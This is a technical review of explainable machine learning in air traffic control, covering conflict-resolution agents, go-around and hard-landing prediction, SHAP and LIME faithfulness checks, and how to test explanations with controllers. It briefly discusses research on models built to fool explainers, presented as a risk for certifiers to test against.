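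Suppose the two aircraft from the encounter are on fixed routes. Mallard would classify them as level, crossing and similar in speed. It might first test a 1,000-foot descent for aircraft 2, find a third aircraft in the way, and choose a climb instead. The record would show the 2.83-mile gap, the rejected descent, the third aircraft and the climb that passed the test, so a controller could see why aircraft 2 shouldn't descend. The third aircraft is the kind of "relevant aircraft" that controllers asked to see in Procter and colleagues' study.

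The plan also shows what will happen next. Each instruction has a condition for giving it and a condition for considering it complete. For example, Mallard might wait until two aircraft have passed each other before returning one to its route. If the wind slows an aircraft down, the instruction comes later. A controller can check on the radar screen whether the aircraft have passed, but can't check a Q-value that way.

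A complete record could be too long to read during live traffic. With six strategies per conflict and three changes in a row, a difficult case could require 259 simulations of the sector. Kent and colleagues therefore propose a detailed replay for training and later review, and a much simpler display for live work. The live display would show planned paths, upcoming clearances, and conflicts with suggested solutions, and controllers could open the reasons if they wanted them.

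The record is faithful because it consists of the steps the program carried out, but it doesn't prove that the choice was good. If Mallard tries a descent before a climb, it does so because experts ranked the strategies that way. The search stops at the first safe plan, so the record can't show whether another plan would have saved fuel. An error in the simulator could also produce a clear explanation of an unsafe clearance.

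Evidence about Mallard is still limited. Controllers and instructors who reviewed example scenarios found its reasoning broadly familiar and suggested changes to how it ranks strategies. In early tests on a few simple scenarios, it resolved conflicts without causing others. Carvell and colleagues have assessed two other agents, Hawk and Falcon, using a method based on controller training, but plan to assess Mallard this way only when it is more mature. Mallard resolves conflicts between one pair of aircraft at a time, so it may struggle with dense groups.

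### Choosing an approach

Rules are easiest to justify in orderly airspace where experts can list the useful manoeuvres. Reinforcement learning has more to offer where experts can't list them, because it can learn responses that nobody specified. Aoulad hadj and colleagues cite one learned agent that resolved about 80% of conflicts in simulation and another approach that reduced conflicts by more than 26% in heavy simulated traffic. Both results come from simplified airspace. An agent that leaves one conflict in five unresolved would also need a reliable way to hand those conflicts to a controller.

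Learned agents also often give too many instructions. Mehmeti's program made about 315 decisions to cross 40 miles, which at 480 knots would be roughly one per second. That is too many for a pilot to follow or for a controller to read an explanation of each. Kent and colleagues cite a method that combines small actions into a single instruction, which would also give the controller one decision to question instead of hundreds.

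Attribution is well suited to the developers of these agents, who can compute it for thousands of simulated encounters and look for odd patterns. For example, SHAP values could reveal that an agent's turns depend heavily on an aircraft that has already landed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of an agent trained in the simulator that Mallard uses, treats explainability as part of the evidence needed to trust the system.

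Developers could also combine learning with Mallard's method of checking by having a learned agent propose a clearance and a separate simulation test it against the surrounding traffic. The controller would then see the planned paths, the smallest gap between aircraft and the aircraft that ruled out other options, without needing an explanation of the neural network. A certifier would learn that the clearance passed the check under the simulated conditions, but not how often the agent would fail to find an acceptable one.

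## Explaining predictions of incidents and unsafe events

Besides conflicts, researchers train models to predict go-arounds, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away, usually to try again. Other models predict hard landings, runway excursions (an aircraft leaving the side or end of the runway) and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind over a short distance). All of these events are rare, which makes them hard to predict and makes explanations of the predictions easy to misread.

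An explanation serves a different purpose during a flight than after it. A controller who gets a go-around alert has a minute or two to decide whether to act and doesn't know whether the aircraft will go around, so the explanation has to help the controller judge the alert. An analyst studying a recorded hard landing wants to find out what led to it.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 1 flight in 1,000 has an unsafe event. A model catches 90% of these events but also raises an alert on 5% of the other flights. With these invented rates, 100,000 flights would produce:

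| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No event | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts are real, or about 1.8%. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

r × p / [ r × p + f × (1 − p) ]

where p is the share of flights with an event, r is the share of events the model catches and f is the share of other flights on which it raises an alert. For half the alerts to be real in this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

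*Predicting Airplane Go-Arounds Using Machine Learning and Open-Source Data* (Figuet, Monstein and colleagues, 2020) reports almost the same result with real flights. The best model, a random forest, predicted half of the go-arounds on one runway at Zurich and raised false alarms on fewer than 7% of landings, but only 2% of its alerts were correct.

If every alert in the invented example came with an explanation, users would read about 55 explanations of false alarms for each one of a real event. SHAP can't distinguish false alarms from real events, because it explains the model's output whether or not the output is right. Two aircraft that are both fast and high may get the same predicted risk and the same explanation, even if only one of them lands normally.

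A developer could help controllers more by grouping past alerts by leading factor and showing what share of each group was real. If 30% of past alerts attributed mainly to an occupied runway were real, but only 1% of those attributed mainly to crosswind, a controller would know which to take seriously.

Because incidents are rare, developers often train on a sample with extra events or fewer normal flights, which inflates the predicted probabilities. If a model trained on equal numbers of events and normal flights gives a flight a 90% risk, the corrected risk is about 0.9% in traffic where 1 flight in 1,000 has an event. On the log-odds scale, this correction lowers the SHAP baseline by 6.9 and leaves the SHAP values unchanged. If an analyst skips it, the user can see the right attributions with a risk that, in this example, is 100 times too high.

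Performance scores also need careful reading, because they depend on how common go-arounds are in the test data. *AI-supported estimation of safety critical wind shear-induced aircraft go-around events* describes a model trained on pilot reports from Hong Kong and explained with SHAP. Its F1 score, which combines the share of events caught with the share of alerts that are real, was 94%. The researchers had balanced the data artificially, and if that included the test data, the score would be lower in ordinary traffic. Zuazo Angulo, in a master's thesis on go-arounds at Spanish airports, reports an accuracy of over 80% up to two minutes ahead. With only 3 or 4 go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, always predicting a landing would be more than 99% accurate, so the 80% figure means little unless the share of go-arounds in the test data is known.

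### Go-around alerts

A model can produce at least as many real alerts as false alarms. For *Time in Advance Go-Around Predictions for Decision Support in Air Traffic Management* (2022), Hernández, Beller and colleagues asked controllers and pilots what they needed, and required as few false alarms as possible, even if the model missed more go-arounds. They trained gradient-boosted trees for Munich and Frankfurt. For *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (2024), Ding, Liu and colleagues used a neural network designed for sequences to predict go-arounds at New York's JFK airport, and gave more weight to catching them.

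| Study | Airport | Approaches | Go-arounds | Distance from runway (nautical miles) | Go-arounds caught | Alerts that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figuet and colleagues | Zurich, one runway | 242,959 | 695 | 5.4 | 50% | 2% |
| Hernández and colleagues | Munich | 219,488 | 773 | 4 | 21% | 91% |
| Hernández and colleagues | Frankfurt | 370,855 | 1,318 | 4 | 43% | 90% |
| Ding and colleagues | JFK | 585,680 | 2,302 | 4 | 92% | 54% |

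The JFK model appears to perform much better than the others, but the studies may cover different kinds of events. About 98% of go-arounds at the German airports began within the last 2 miles, whereas 130 of the 231 in the JFK test data had begun before that point.

The JFK network's results far from the runway also need checking. The network caught 92% of go-arounds at 10 miles, while the German models caught 6% and 24% at 8 miles. One of the network's most important inputs is the time the aircraft ahead spends on the runway, which nobody knows until that aircraft has left it. If the training data included the full time before the aircraft had left, the network was using leaked information, so a developer should check this input first.

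Hernández and colleagues used SHAP to rank the inputs. At Frankfurt, 4 miles out, the highest-ranked were the aircraft's deviation from the runway centreline and its energy, a combination of height and speed. Both make sense, since an aircraft that is badly aligned or too fast may have to go around. At Munich, the top input was the week of the year, which wasn't among the top 20 at Frankfurt.

The data ran from April 2018 to February 2020, so each week of the year appeared at most twice, and a few days of storms could have made one week look dangerous. The researchers split the flights at random, so flights from the same days were probably in both the training and the test data. Learning this pattern would then have raised the model's test score even if the pattern didn't recur in other years. Testing the model on a later year would show whether the week of the year helps prediction, though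 controllers couldn't act on it either way.

For JFK, Ding and colleagues ranked the inputs by permutation importance. The most important were the runway time of the aircraft ahead, the number of objects on the runway and the approaching aircraft's energy. To explain a single flight, they multiplied each input's importance by how far its value was from average in the risky direction, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

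Suppose the gap behind the aircraft ahead has an importance of 4 and is 2 standard deviations shorter than average, while crosswind has an importance of 1 and is 2 standard deviations stronger than average. Multiplying importance by deviation gives 8 and 2, so the gap's share is 80% and the crosswind's is 20%. The researchers chose which direction counts as risky for each factor, and the calculation never runs the network on the flight. If the network had wrongly learned that crosswind makes a go-around less likely, the display would still list crosswind as a reason for the alert. The shares would be the same whether the predicted risk was 79% or 11%. SHAP values would show both the direction the network had learned and the size of the effect.

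Some of the false alarms in the table may also have been warnings of real danger. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 3% of unstable approaches, those outside the airline's limits for things like speed and height, end in a go-around. An alert for an aircraft that is far too fast counts as false if the pilot lands anyway, even though going around might have been safer. The explanation for such an alert could therefore identify the danger correctly even though the pilot didn't go around as predicted. A model trained to predict unstable approaches instead of go-arounds would avoid this mismatch.

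### What a controller does with an alert

*Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) tested go-around alerts in a simple simulation with five controllers. One aircraft approached a runway in poor visibility while another waited to take off from it. The researchers scripted the alerts, some true and some false, to appear when the arriving aircraft was 6, 4 or 2 miles away.

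Without an alert, a go-around brought the two aircraft within 1.93 miles of each other horizontally and 48 metres vertically, less than the required 3 miles or 300 metres. With a true alert at 4 miles, the controller prevented this by keeping the departing aircraft on the ground until the other had turned away. The alert also cut instructions and coordination calls from six to four.

A false alert at 4 miles caused the go-around it predicted. The departing aircraft was already on the runway, but because of the alert, the controller didn't clear it for take-off. It blocked the runway, so the controller had to tell the arriving aircraft, which would otherwise have landed, to go around. A developer who later compared alerts with outcomes would count this alert as correct. Records of alerts should therefore include what the controller did, or the model's accuracy will look better than it is.

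At 6 miles, a false alert wasted a take-off slot, but the arriving aircraft still landed. At 2 miles, the departing aircraft already had its take-off clearance, so alerts had no effect, whether true or false.

The simulated aircraft approached at 135 knots, which leaves about 107 seconds from the 4-mile point to the runway. A useful explanation at that point would be one the controller can check at a glance, such as "aircraft ahead still on the runway". It would also suggest what to do, since the controller can tell an aircraft to leave the runway quickly but can't correct an unstable approach for the pilot. The controllers in the exercise saw no explanations, so we don't know whether one would have helped them reject the false alert.

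Forecasts made further ahead give users more time to read the explanations. *A Decision Support System for Safer Airplane Landings* (2021) uses XGBoost to predict runway conditions and SHAP to explain each prediction. When the model predicts a slippery runway, an airport operator can send out a snowplough.

Hong Kong has been testing an hourly wind-shear forecast that extends up to 72 hours ahead since April 2025. According to ICAO's *Probabilistic Low-Level Windshear Forecasting for Hong Kong International Airport* (2026), a paper for a meeting of the United Nations aviation agency, flow managers use it in trials for planning, particularly when tropical cyclones approach. The model is also XGBoost. It scored 0.4 on a measure that divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events, so at least 40% of its warnings were right.

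The paper reports no SHAP values, but it explains one error. During a cyclone in September 2025, the forecast probability stayed high after the wind shear had eased. When the forecasters ran the same model with measured winds instead of predicted ones, the probability fell as it should have. The error therefore came from the weather forecast, not the wind-shear model. SHAP values for the original run could have attributed the high probability to the wind, but they couldn't have shown that the wind forecast was wrong.

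### Analysis after the event

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied hard landings, which they defined as touchdowns with a vertical acceleration of at least 1.5 g. They found 282 in the recorded data of 37,929 Airbus A320 flights and added 422 normal landings for comparison. Their system converts flight data from the last 30 seconds before touchdown into phrases such as "extremely low" or "slightly high". A gradient-boosted model estimates whether the landing was hard. A language model then receives the phrases, that estimate and two similar past landings, and produces its own classification and an explanation.

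The best versions classified 81.6% of the test landings correctly, compared with 80.1% for the best existing method. The published percentages fit a test set of 141 landings, so the difference is two landings. One version caught 36 of 56 hard landings and raised 6 false alarms on 85 normal ones, so 86% of its alerts were correct. At the actual rate of hard landings, about 7 per 1,000, only about 6% of its alerts would be correct. This matters less for analysis than for live alerts, because the flight recorder already shows which landings were hard.

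The explanation is therefore the useful part. Xu and colleagues examine one in detail, for a landing in which the aircraft took 2.25 seconds to descend the last 20 feet. The language model suggested that the pilot had raised the nose too late to slow the descent, then corrected abruptly. The recorded height, pitch and control inputs were consistent with this account.

Part of the explanation only restates the event, however. Descending 20 feet in 2.25 seconds is an average of 533 feet per minute, so a short time to touchdown just means that the aircraft descended fast. The system's counterfactual, taking more than 3.5 seconds, just means descending more slowly. SHAP has the same problem when inputs come from just before the event, because they predict it well without showing how it developed. An analyst could exclude data from the last few seconds and see which earlier inputs still matter.

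The system also identified the pilot's actions as the main cause and the wind as secondary. Xu and colleagues count this in its favour, but they had instructed the language model to relate unusual readings to pilot operations and aerodynamics, so its answer is weak evidence that the pilot was the cause. The language models they used, including GPT-3.5, were well behind today's best. Newer ones may write better accounts, but the same instruction would still bias them towards blaming the pilot.

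*A Dual Two-Stage Attention-based Model for interpretable hard landing prediction* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights instead. These are numbers inside a neural network that control how much it draws on each part of the input. Here they show which moments and flight parameters the model drew on most for each landing. Xu and colleagues point out that an expert still has to turn such weights into an account of what happened.

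Analysts can also use attributions to choose what to investigate further. *Causal modeling and risk assessment of runway excursion events* used SHAP values from an XGBoost model to select risk factors from data on 1,345 Boeing 737-700 flights, then used a separate method to estimate which factors led to which others. This is a sensible division of work, but the selection can drop a real cause. Excessive speed can lead to a late touchdown, and the model may attribute the risk to the touchdown instead of the speed, just as the hour of day lost its attribution once the delay model included the aircraft's lateness. Speed would then be left out of the causal analysis. The causal method also assumes, among other things, that effects are linear, so the links it finds are hypotheses for safety analysts to test.

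A model trained on incident reports learns only about events that somebody reported. Suppose there are 10 serious and 100 minor incidents by day, and the same numbers at night. Crews report every serious incident, but only 90 of the minor ones by day and 40 at night. Serious incidents then make up 10% of the daytime reports and 20% of the night-time ones. If a model predicts severity from these reports, night will receive a positive attribution, even though incidents at night were no more likely to be serious.

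The text of a report can also reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict, because its writer knew how the event ended. Words such as "hospital" may therefore get large attributions in a severity model. An analyst who wants to find causes should remove anything written about the outcome before training the model.

### A test case with synthetic data

Real incident data are scarce and often confidential. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Risk Forecasting in Air Traffic Control* (Rodrigues and Creen, 2026) therefore uses artificially generated records of controllers' workload, weather, staffing and other conditions, and of whether an incident occurred. Gradient-boosted trees predicted the incidents with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for logistic regression. SHAP ranked workload as the most influential factor, followed by weather severity. Experience and good staffing lowered the predicted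 risk.

Rodrigues and Creen argue that the match between these results and established safety theory makes the models more credible. But they had designed the data to reflect realistic conditions, so the match could simply be their own assumptions coming back. Suppose a researcher generates incidents with this rule:

log-odds of an incident = −5 + 2 × workload + 1 × weather − 0.5 × experience

If the three inputs vary independently and by similar amounts, the SHAP values for a model that learns the rule well will rank workload first, weather second and experience third. Changing the 2 in the rule to 0.2 will move workload to last place. Neither ranking is evidence about real controllers. Rodrigues and Creen also note that the results of a simpler statistical model match the SHAP values, but they fitted both models to the same artificial records, so both would pick up the same built-in pattern.

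The AUC and the estimated benefit of 10 to 15 fewer missed incidents per 1,000 controller sessions have the same limitation, because both depend on how much randomness the researchers added. The article doesn't give the number of records or incidents, but the model's Brier score of 0.058, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, indicates roughly how common incidents were. Always predicting the average incident rate p would score p × (1 − p). If the model's score is lower than that, more than 6% of the records contained an incident, far more than the 1 in 1,000 of the earlier example.

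Synthetic data are useful for testing an explanation method because the researcher knows the rule that generated them. With the rule above, an analyst could calculate the correct SHAP values and compare them with those from the trained model. The analyst could then make workload and weather rise together, delete some of the records or make incidents rarer, and see when the explanations become inaccurate. Rodrigues and Creen have published their data and code, so others could run this test. Testing whether workload is the main source of risk in practice would require records from working control centres.

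## How to check that an explanation is true to the model

A faithful explanation describes what the model computes, including its mistakes. If a delay model has wrongly learned that flights leave late on Tuesdays, a faithful explanation of a Tuesday flight will list the day as a factor. An analyst can therefore check faithfulness by running the explainer and the model under different conditions, without knowing why the flight was late. Five checks are useful, starting with the simplest. EASA has an objective on the validity of explanations, so developers should keep the results of these checks.

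### Run the explainer again

Explaining the same flight twice with the same settings should give the same numbers. TreeSHAP always does this because it is exact, but KernelSHAP and LIME use random samples, so their results can vary. Suppose one run on the Lisbon flight attributes 11 minutes to the late aircraft and 5 to the slot, and the next attributes 7 and 9. The ranking then depends on the sampling, and the analyst needs more samples before reporting it.

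The analyst should also retrain the model with a different random seed and explain the same flights again. If the ranking of inputs changes, both explanations may still be true to their models, because two models can make nearly the same predictions from different inputs. But either ranking is then poor evidence about delays in general.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order all at once. In gradient boosting, when two inputs are nearly identical, the one that the first tree happens to split on gets most of the credit, because the other adds little information for later trees to use. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets the paper surveyed.

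Their test for a pair of inputs needs about five retrained models. For each model, the analyst subtracts one input's average SHAP size from the other's, then calculates

Z = |mean difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of models)

If the differences are 2, −1, 3, −2 and 1 minutes, the mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is 2.1 and Z is about 0.65. Caraker and colleagues count a pair as unstable when Z is below 1.96, so the analyst should report these two inputs as tied. With only five models, the usual statistical threshold would be 2.78, which is stricter.

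Averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models reduced changes in the order of the features to below 1%. However, the average describes all the models together, so an investigator who wants to know why an alert appeared needs the SHAP values of the one model that was running.

### Change the baseline

For the Lisbon flight, the aircraft ranked first whether the baseline was the network's averages or the congested airport's, so an analyst can rely on that ranking. The slot's attribution fell from 7 minutes to 2 when the baseline changed, so it means little unless the analyst also states the baseline. An explanation fails this check if its top-ranked input, or the sign of an attribution, depends on an arbitrary baseline.

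Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, compared two baselines for Integrated Gradients, one setting every input to its average and the other to its minimum. The average baseline was generally worse for working out how a network would respond to changes in its inputs, but they saw no way to know this in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

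Enouen and Liu (2025) point out in *InstaSHAP* that single-case baselines are especially risky with yes/no inputs. For example, if neither the baseline flight nor the explained flight has a flow restriction, the restriction input gets an attribution of zero, even if imposing a restriction would add 20 minutes to the predicted delay.

### Change the top inputs and watch the output

The analyst replaces the top-ranked inputs with values from other flights and records how much the prediction changes, then does the same with low-ranked inputs. The explanation fails if replacing the top-ranked inputs changes the prediction no more than replacing the low-ranked ones. Islam and colleagues ran a similar test on a delay model by multiplying its inputs, and SHAP did better than LIME.

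A good explanation can also fail this test. If a model uses the longer of two waits and the two are equal, removing either one does not change the prediction, so the analyst should also change the top-ranked inputs together. If the replacement values create impossible flights, the model's output may be meaningless. Taking those values from flights that are similar in other respects reduces this problem.

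### Compare explainers

Two algorithms that compute the same kind of SHAP value from the same background flights should agree, apart from sampling error. If they don't, one of them probably has a bug or the wrong settings.

SHAP and LIME can disagree without either being wrong. If a flight's aircraft is exactly as late as average, SHAP assigns lateness a value of zero, while LIME assigns it 0.8, its coefficient in the readable formula. Multiplying LIME's coefficient by the input's difference from its average makes the two comparable, and also gives zero here. If they still disagree about the leading inputs, the analyst should go back to changing those inputs directly.

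Agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that their explanations are true to the model. Both methods run the model on altered flights, and if those flights are unrealistic, they can cause the same error in both explanations.

### Test a model whose workings are known

The analyst can also replace the trained model with a formula and leave the rest of the software unchanged. With the readable delay formula and the network's averages, the software should return 16 minutes for the aircraft and 7 for the slot. If it returns 7 and 16, somebody has probably mixed up the column names. Adding an input that the formula ignores, such as a random number, also helps, because its interventional SHAP value should be exactly zero.

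A harder case has two inputs that always equal each other. Suppose both are 30 for the flight in question and average 10 across all flights. Model 1 returns the first input, and model 2 returns the average of the two. Both predict 30 here, and their predictions never differ on real flights. Their SHAP values can differ, however:

| Method | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 20 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
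| Conditional SHAP | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

With the interventional method, learning the first input in model 1 raises the expected output from 10 to 30, and learning the second never changes it. In model 2, learning either input raises the expected output by 10, regardless of the order.

With the conditional method, learning either input also reveals the other. Whichever input comes first raises the expected output from 10 to 30, and the other adds nothing. Each input therefore gets 10, the average over the two orders. The calculation uses only the models' outputs on real flights, so it gives the same result for each model.

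The difference between the models matters if a data feed fails. If the first input gets stuck at 10, model 1 predicts 10 and model 2 predicts 20. An engineer responsible for those feeds needs the interventional values. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example, with a model that returns one of two correlated inputs, to argue that conditional values can mislead. But Aas and colleagues, whom Sarpong and Commey cite, prefer conditional values for risk management.

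### Overlapping inputs in delay models

Delay models often have inputs that overlap. Suppose an aircraft has a scheduled turnaround of 55 minutes but arrives 25 minutes late, so the available turnaround is 30 minutes. Any two of these numbers determine the third, so a model that has all three can learn the same predictions in several ways. One model might use only the available turnaround, while another uses the scheduled turnaround and the inbound delay. SHAP could then attribute the same predicted delay to a short turnaround in the first model and to a late aircraft in the second. An airline might respond to the short turnaround by changing its schedule, and to the late aircraft by investigating the previous flight.

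The interventional method may also combine a 55-minute scheduled turnaround and a 25-minute inbound delay with 50 available minutes, which is impossible because 55 minus 25 is 30. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about any input calculated from others.

Conditional values have a different problem, which is that adding a copy of an input can change the ranking. Take a model with two inputs, aircraft lateness and a flow restriction. It expects a delay of 10 minutes when neither is known, 22 when only the lateness is known, 18 when only the restriction is known and 38 when both are. The calculation by Kumar and colleagues for duplicate inputs then gives these conditional SHAP values:

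| Inputs | Lateness | Copy of lateness | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 16 | – | 12 |
| Three | 7.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 |

The restriction moves from second place to first, although the predictions haven't changed. Adding the two lateness values gives 14.7 minutes, which puts lateness back in first place but is still less than the original 16. Treating lateness and its copy as a single input during the calculation gives 16. An analyst should therefore group overlapping inputs before computing SHAP values and report one number for each group. For example, an "aircraft rotation" group would include everything about the aircraft's previous flight and its time on the ground.

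How developers train a model also affects its explanations. In a gene experiment, Chen and colleagues found that interventional values identified more of the important genes when the model spread its weight across correlated inputs. Developers could train a delay model to do the same, but the explanations would describe that model, so it would have to be the one in service.

### Models that deceive the explainer

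Someone could design a model to exploit the unrealistic cases that explainers create. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the altered ones, so the explanations looked fair. In flow management, for example, a model could classify a storm restriction under a clear sky as artificial and switch to a harmless formula.

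*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks. Whichever explainer is used, a certifier who doesn't trust a supplier should also test the model on records of real flights, for example by comparing its outputs for pairs that are nearly identical except for the suspect input.

### Attributions that hide how the model responds

A positive SHAP value doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single input x, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their model is 2 − (x − 1)². It is useful to compare it with a second model, 2x:

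| | 2 − (x − 1)² | 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0 | 0 |
| Output at x = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP value at x = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Output at x = 2 | 1 | 4 |

The SHAP values are the same, but raising x from 1 to 2 lowers one output and raises the other.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method whose attributions add up to the prediction and treat each input separately when the model is a simple sum. If the model type is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, these attributions alone can't guarantee a better-than-random answer about how the output responds to small changes in the inputs. This is because an attribution also depends on the model's behavior at the baseline, which may be far from the case being explained.

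They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simple slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data. The tests didn't include gradient-boosted trees. Slopes wouldn't help with those models, because their outputs change in steps and the slope is zero almost everywhere.

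Enouen and Liu reply that testing SHAP as if it measured slopes is a mistake, because it measures how far an input moves the prediction from the average. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the practical warning still applies, since an airline usually wants to know what would happen if something changed.

Rerunning the model answers that question directly, although checking for sensitivity to small changes in many inputs takes longer. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, for ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms, if the model's output can't change too steeply. At a tenth of a millisecond per run, that would take two seconds.

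### Zero for an input that matters

In February 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), showed that SHAP can give zero to an input that determines a prediction and credit one that has no effect on it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, include a small example that works equally well with flights. Suppose a model predicts these delays in minutes, and the four combinations are equally common:

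| | Clear weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved slot | 20 | 20 |
| No reserved slot | −10 | 30 |

The model's baseline prediction is 15. For a flight that has a reserved slot and faces a storm, the model predicts 20, and SHAP attributes 0 to the slot and 5 to the storm. Yet the prediction would still be 20 in clear weather, but would rise to 30 if the flight lost its slot.

The slot's attribution is zero because two effects cancel out. Learning about the slot raises the expected delay by 5 minutes when the weather is unknown and lowers it by 5 minutes when the storm is known. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the same kind of cancellation.

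Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) addressed the possible objection that such examples are artificial. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, they found the same problem in models whose output is a number that changes smoothly with the input. The problem therefore isn't confined to unusual models, but their results don't show how often it affects models trained on real traffic.

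Enouen and Liu point out that an input with an attribution of zero in one case can still be important overall. The slot's attribution would be 10 minutes for a flight in clear weather, so an analyst looking at many flights would see that it matters. Someone reading only the explanation for the stormy flight would not, so the analyst should also show how the prediction changes when each input changes.

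The 2026 paper proposes replacing SHAP's definition of v(S) with one that equals 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the prediction, whatever the other inputs are, and 0 otherwise. The slot then gets a score of 1 and the storm gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues compared the new rankings with SHAP's on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, and the averages for three gradient-boosted models were only 0.05 to 0.43.

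SHAP and the new scores measure different things, so those low scores don't mean SHAP was wrong in every case. The new scores identify inputs that fix the prediction, while SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. A controller could use the new scores to check whether a conflict alert would remain under any wind, but an airline couldn't use them to decide how many minutes of delay to attribute to a late aircraft.

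Enouen and Liu also suggest a way to tell when SHAP values are likely to hide something. The analyst trains an additive model, which is a sum of one curve per input, on the same data. If this model is as accurate as the original, interactions probably matter little and SHAP is generally reliable. If it is clearly less accurate, the analyst should be cautious. The check would give a warning in the example above, because no sum of separate slot and weather effects can reproduce the four delays.

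However, it doesn't solve the problem of overlapping inputs. The two models with identical inputs are already additive and would pass perfectly, but the interventional values still depend on which model the developer happened to train.

### Using an interpretable model instead

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be equivalent to it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also rejected the assumption that interpretable models are usually less accurate.

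Enouen and Liu's check strengthens this argument. If an additive model is just as accurate, the developer can deploy it and show users its curves instead of using SHAP. Evidence from air traffic is still limited. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, a case-based model appeared to predict delays better than XGBoost, but it may have relied on duplicate messages in the data.

Analysts still have to think about correlated inputs when a model is interpretable. Anyone can read the two formulas in the earlier example, but someone who saw only model 1 might conclude that the second input has nothing to do with delays. But with an interpretable model, analysts can see exactly what the model uses and concentrate on whether that makes sense.

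### Evidence from aircraft engines

The closest engineering evidence comes from the aircraft-engine study by Solís-Martín and colleagues. They used simulated engine data and scored each explanation method on eight measures, averaged over 256 samples. Three of those measures correspond closely to checks an analyst would make (higher is better):

| Method and replacement values | Same input, same explanation | Similar inputs, similar explanations | Effect of removing top inputs |
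|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, segment averages | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| SHAP, zeros | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| LIME, segment averages | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| LIME, zeros | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Saliency map | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The choice of replacement values made more difference to repeatability and to the effect of removing top inputs than the choice between SHAP and LIME. This may be because replacing a segment of a signal with that segment's average removes the ups and downs but keeps the overall level, so the network may still have most of the information. Zeros removed the level too, because the researchers had scaled the signals so that zero was each signal's average over the data.

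Grad-CAM had the highest score on five of the eight measures, but it tied with other methods on two of them. On another two, a lower score would seem better, because they measure how much the prediction error changes when unimportant inputs are removed and how much that change varies. Grad-CAM's clearest advantage is that it gives similar explanations for similar inputs.

These results are most relevant to neural networks that take recorded trajectories or radar data as input. They are less relevant to tree-based delay models, because TreeSHAP gives the same explanation every time and the models' inputs are already separate columns.

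In conflict detection, similar inputs may need different explanations. In the earlier encounter, turning aircraft 2 left by 5° removed the conflict, while turning it right by 5° reduced the gap to 0.2 miles. An explanation that stayed the same across those headings would score well for stability but miss the difference that matters to the controller.

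## How to test explanations with air traffic controllers

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still slow a controller down or make bad advice look convincing. Checking the explanation against the model won't reveal these problems, so researchers also have to test it with controllers.

### Choosing a measure

Five measures are useful, and each can mislead:

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
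|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Ask for a rating after each exercise | Trust can rise when the advice is poor |
| Acceptance of advice | Count how often controllers follow it | Following bad advice counts as a success |
| Correct rejection | Plant bad advice and count how often controllers refuse it | Frequent errors put participants on their guard |
| Workload | Ask for a rating or record brain activity | It can fall because the controller has stopped checking |
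| Time taken | Time the decision from when the advice appears | A fast decision can be wrong |

Suppose a program offers 100 clearances, 80 good and 20 bad, and researchers test it with and without an explanation (the numbers are invented):

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| With explanation | 76 | 14 | 90 |

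Acceptance rises from 64% to 90%, and stated trust would probably rise too. Correct decisions also rise, from 76 to 82, because most of the advice is good. But the controllers accept 14 bad clearances instead of 4. Rejecting a good clearance usually wastes a little time, while accepting a bad one can cause a loss of separation. A test should therefore report acceptance of good and bad advice separately.

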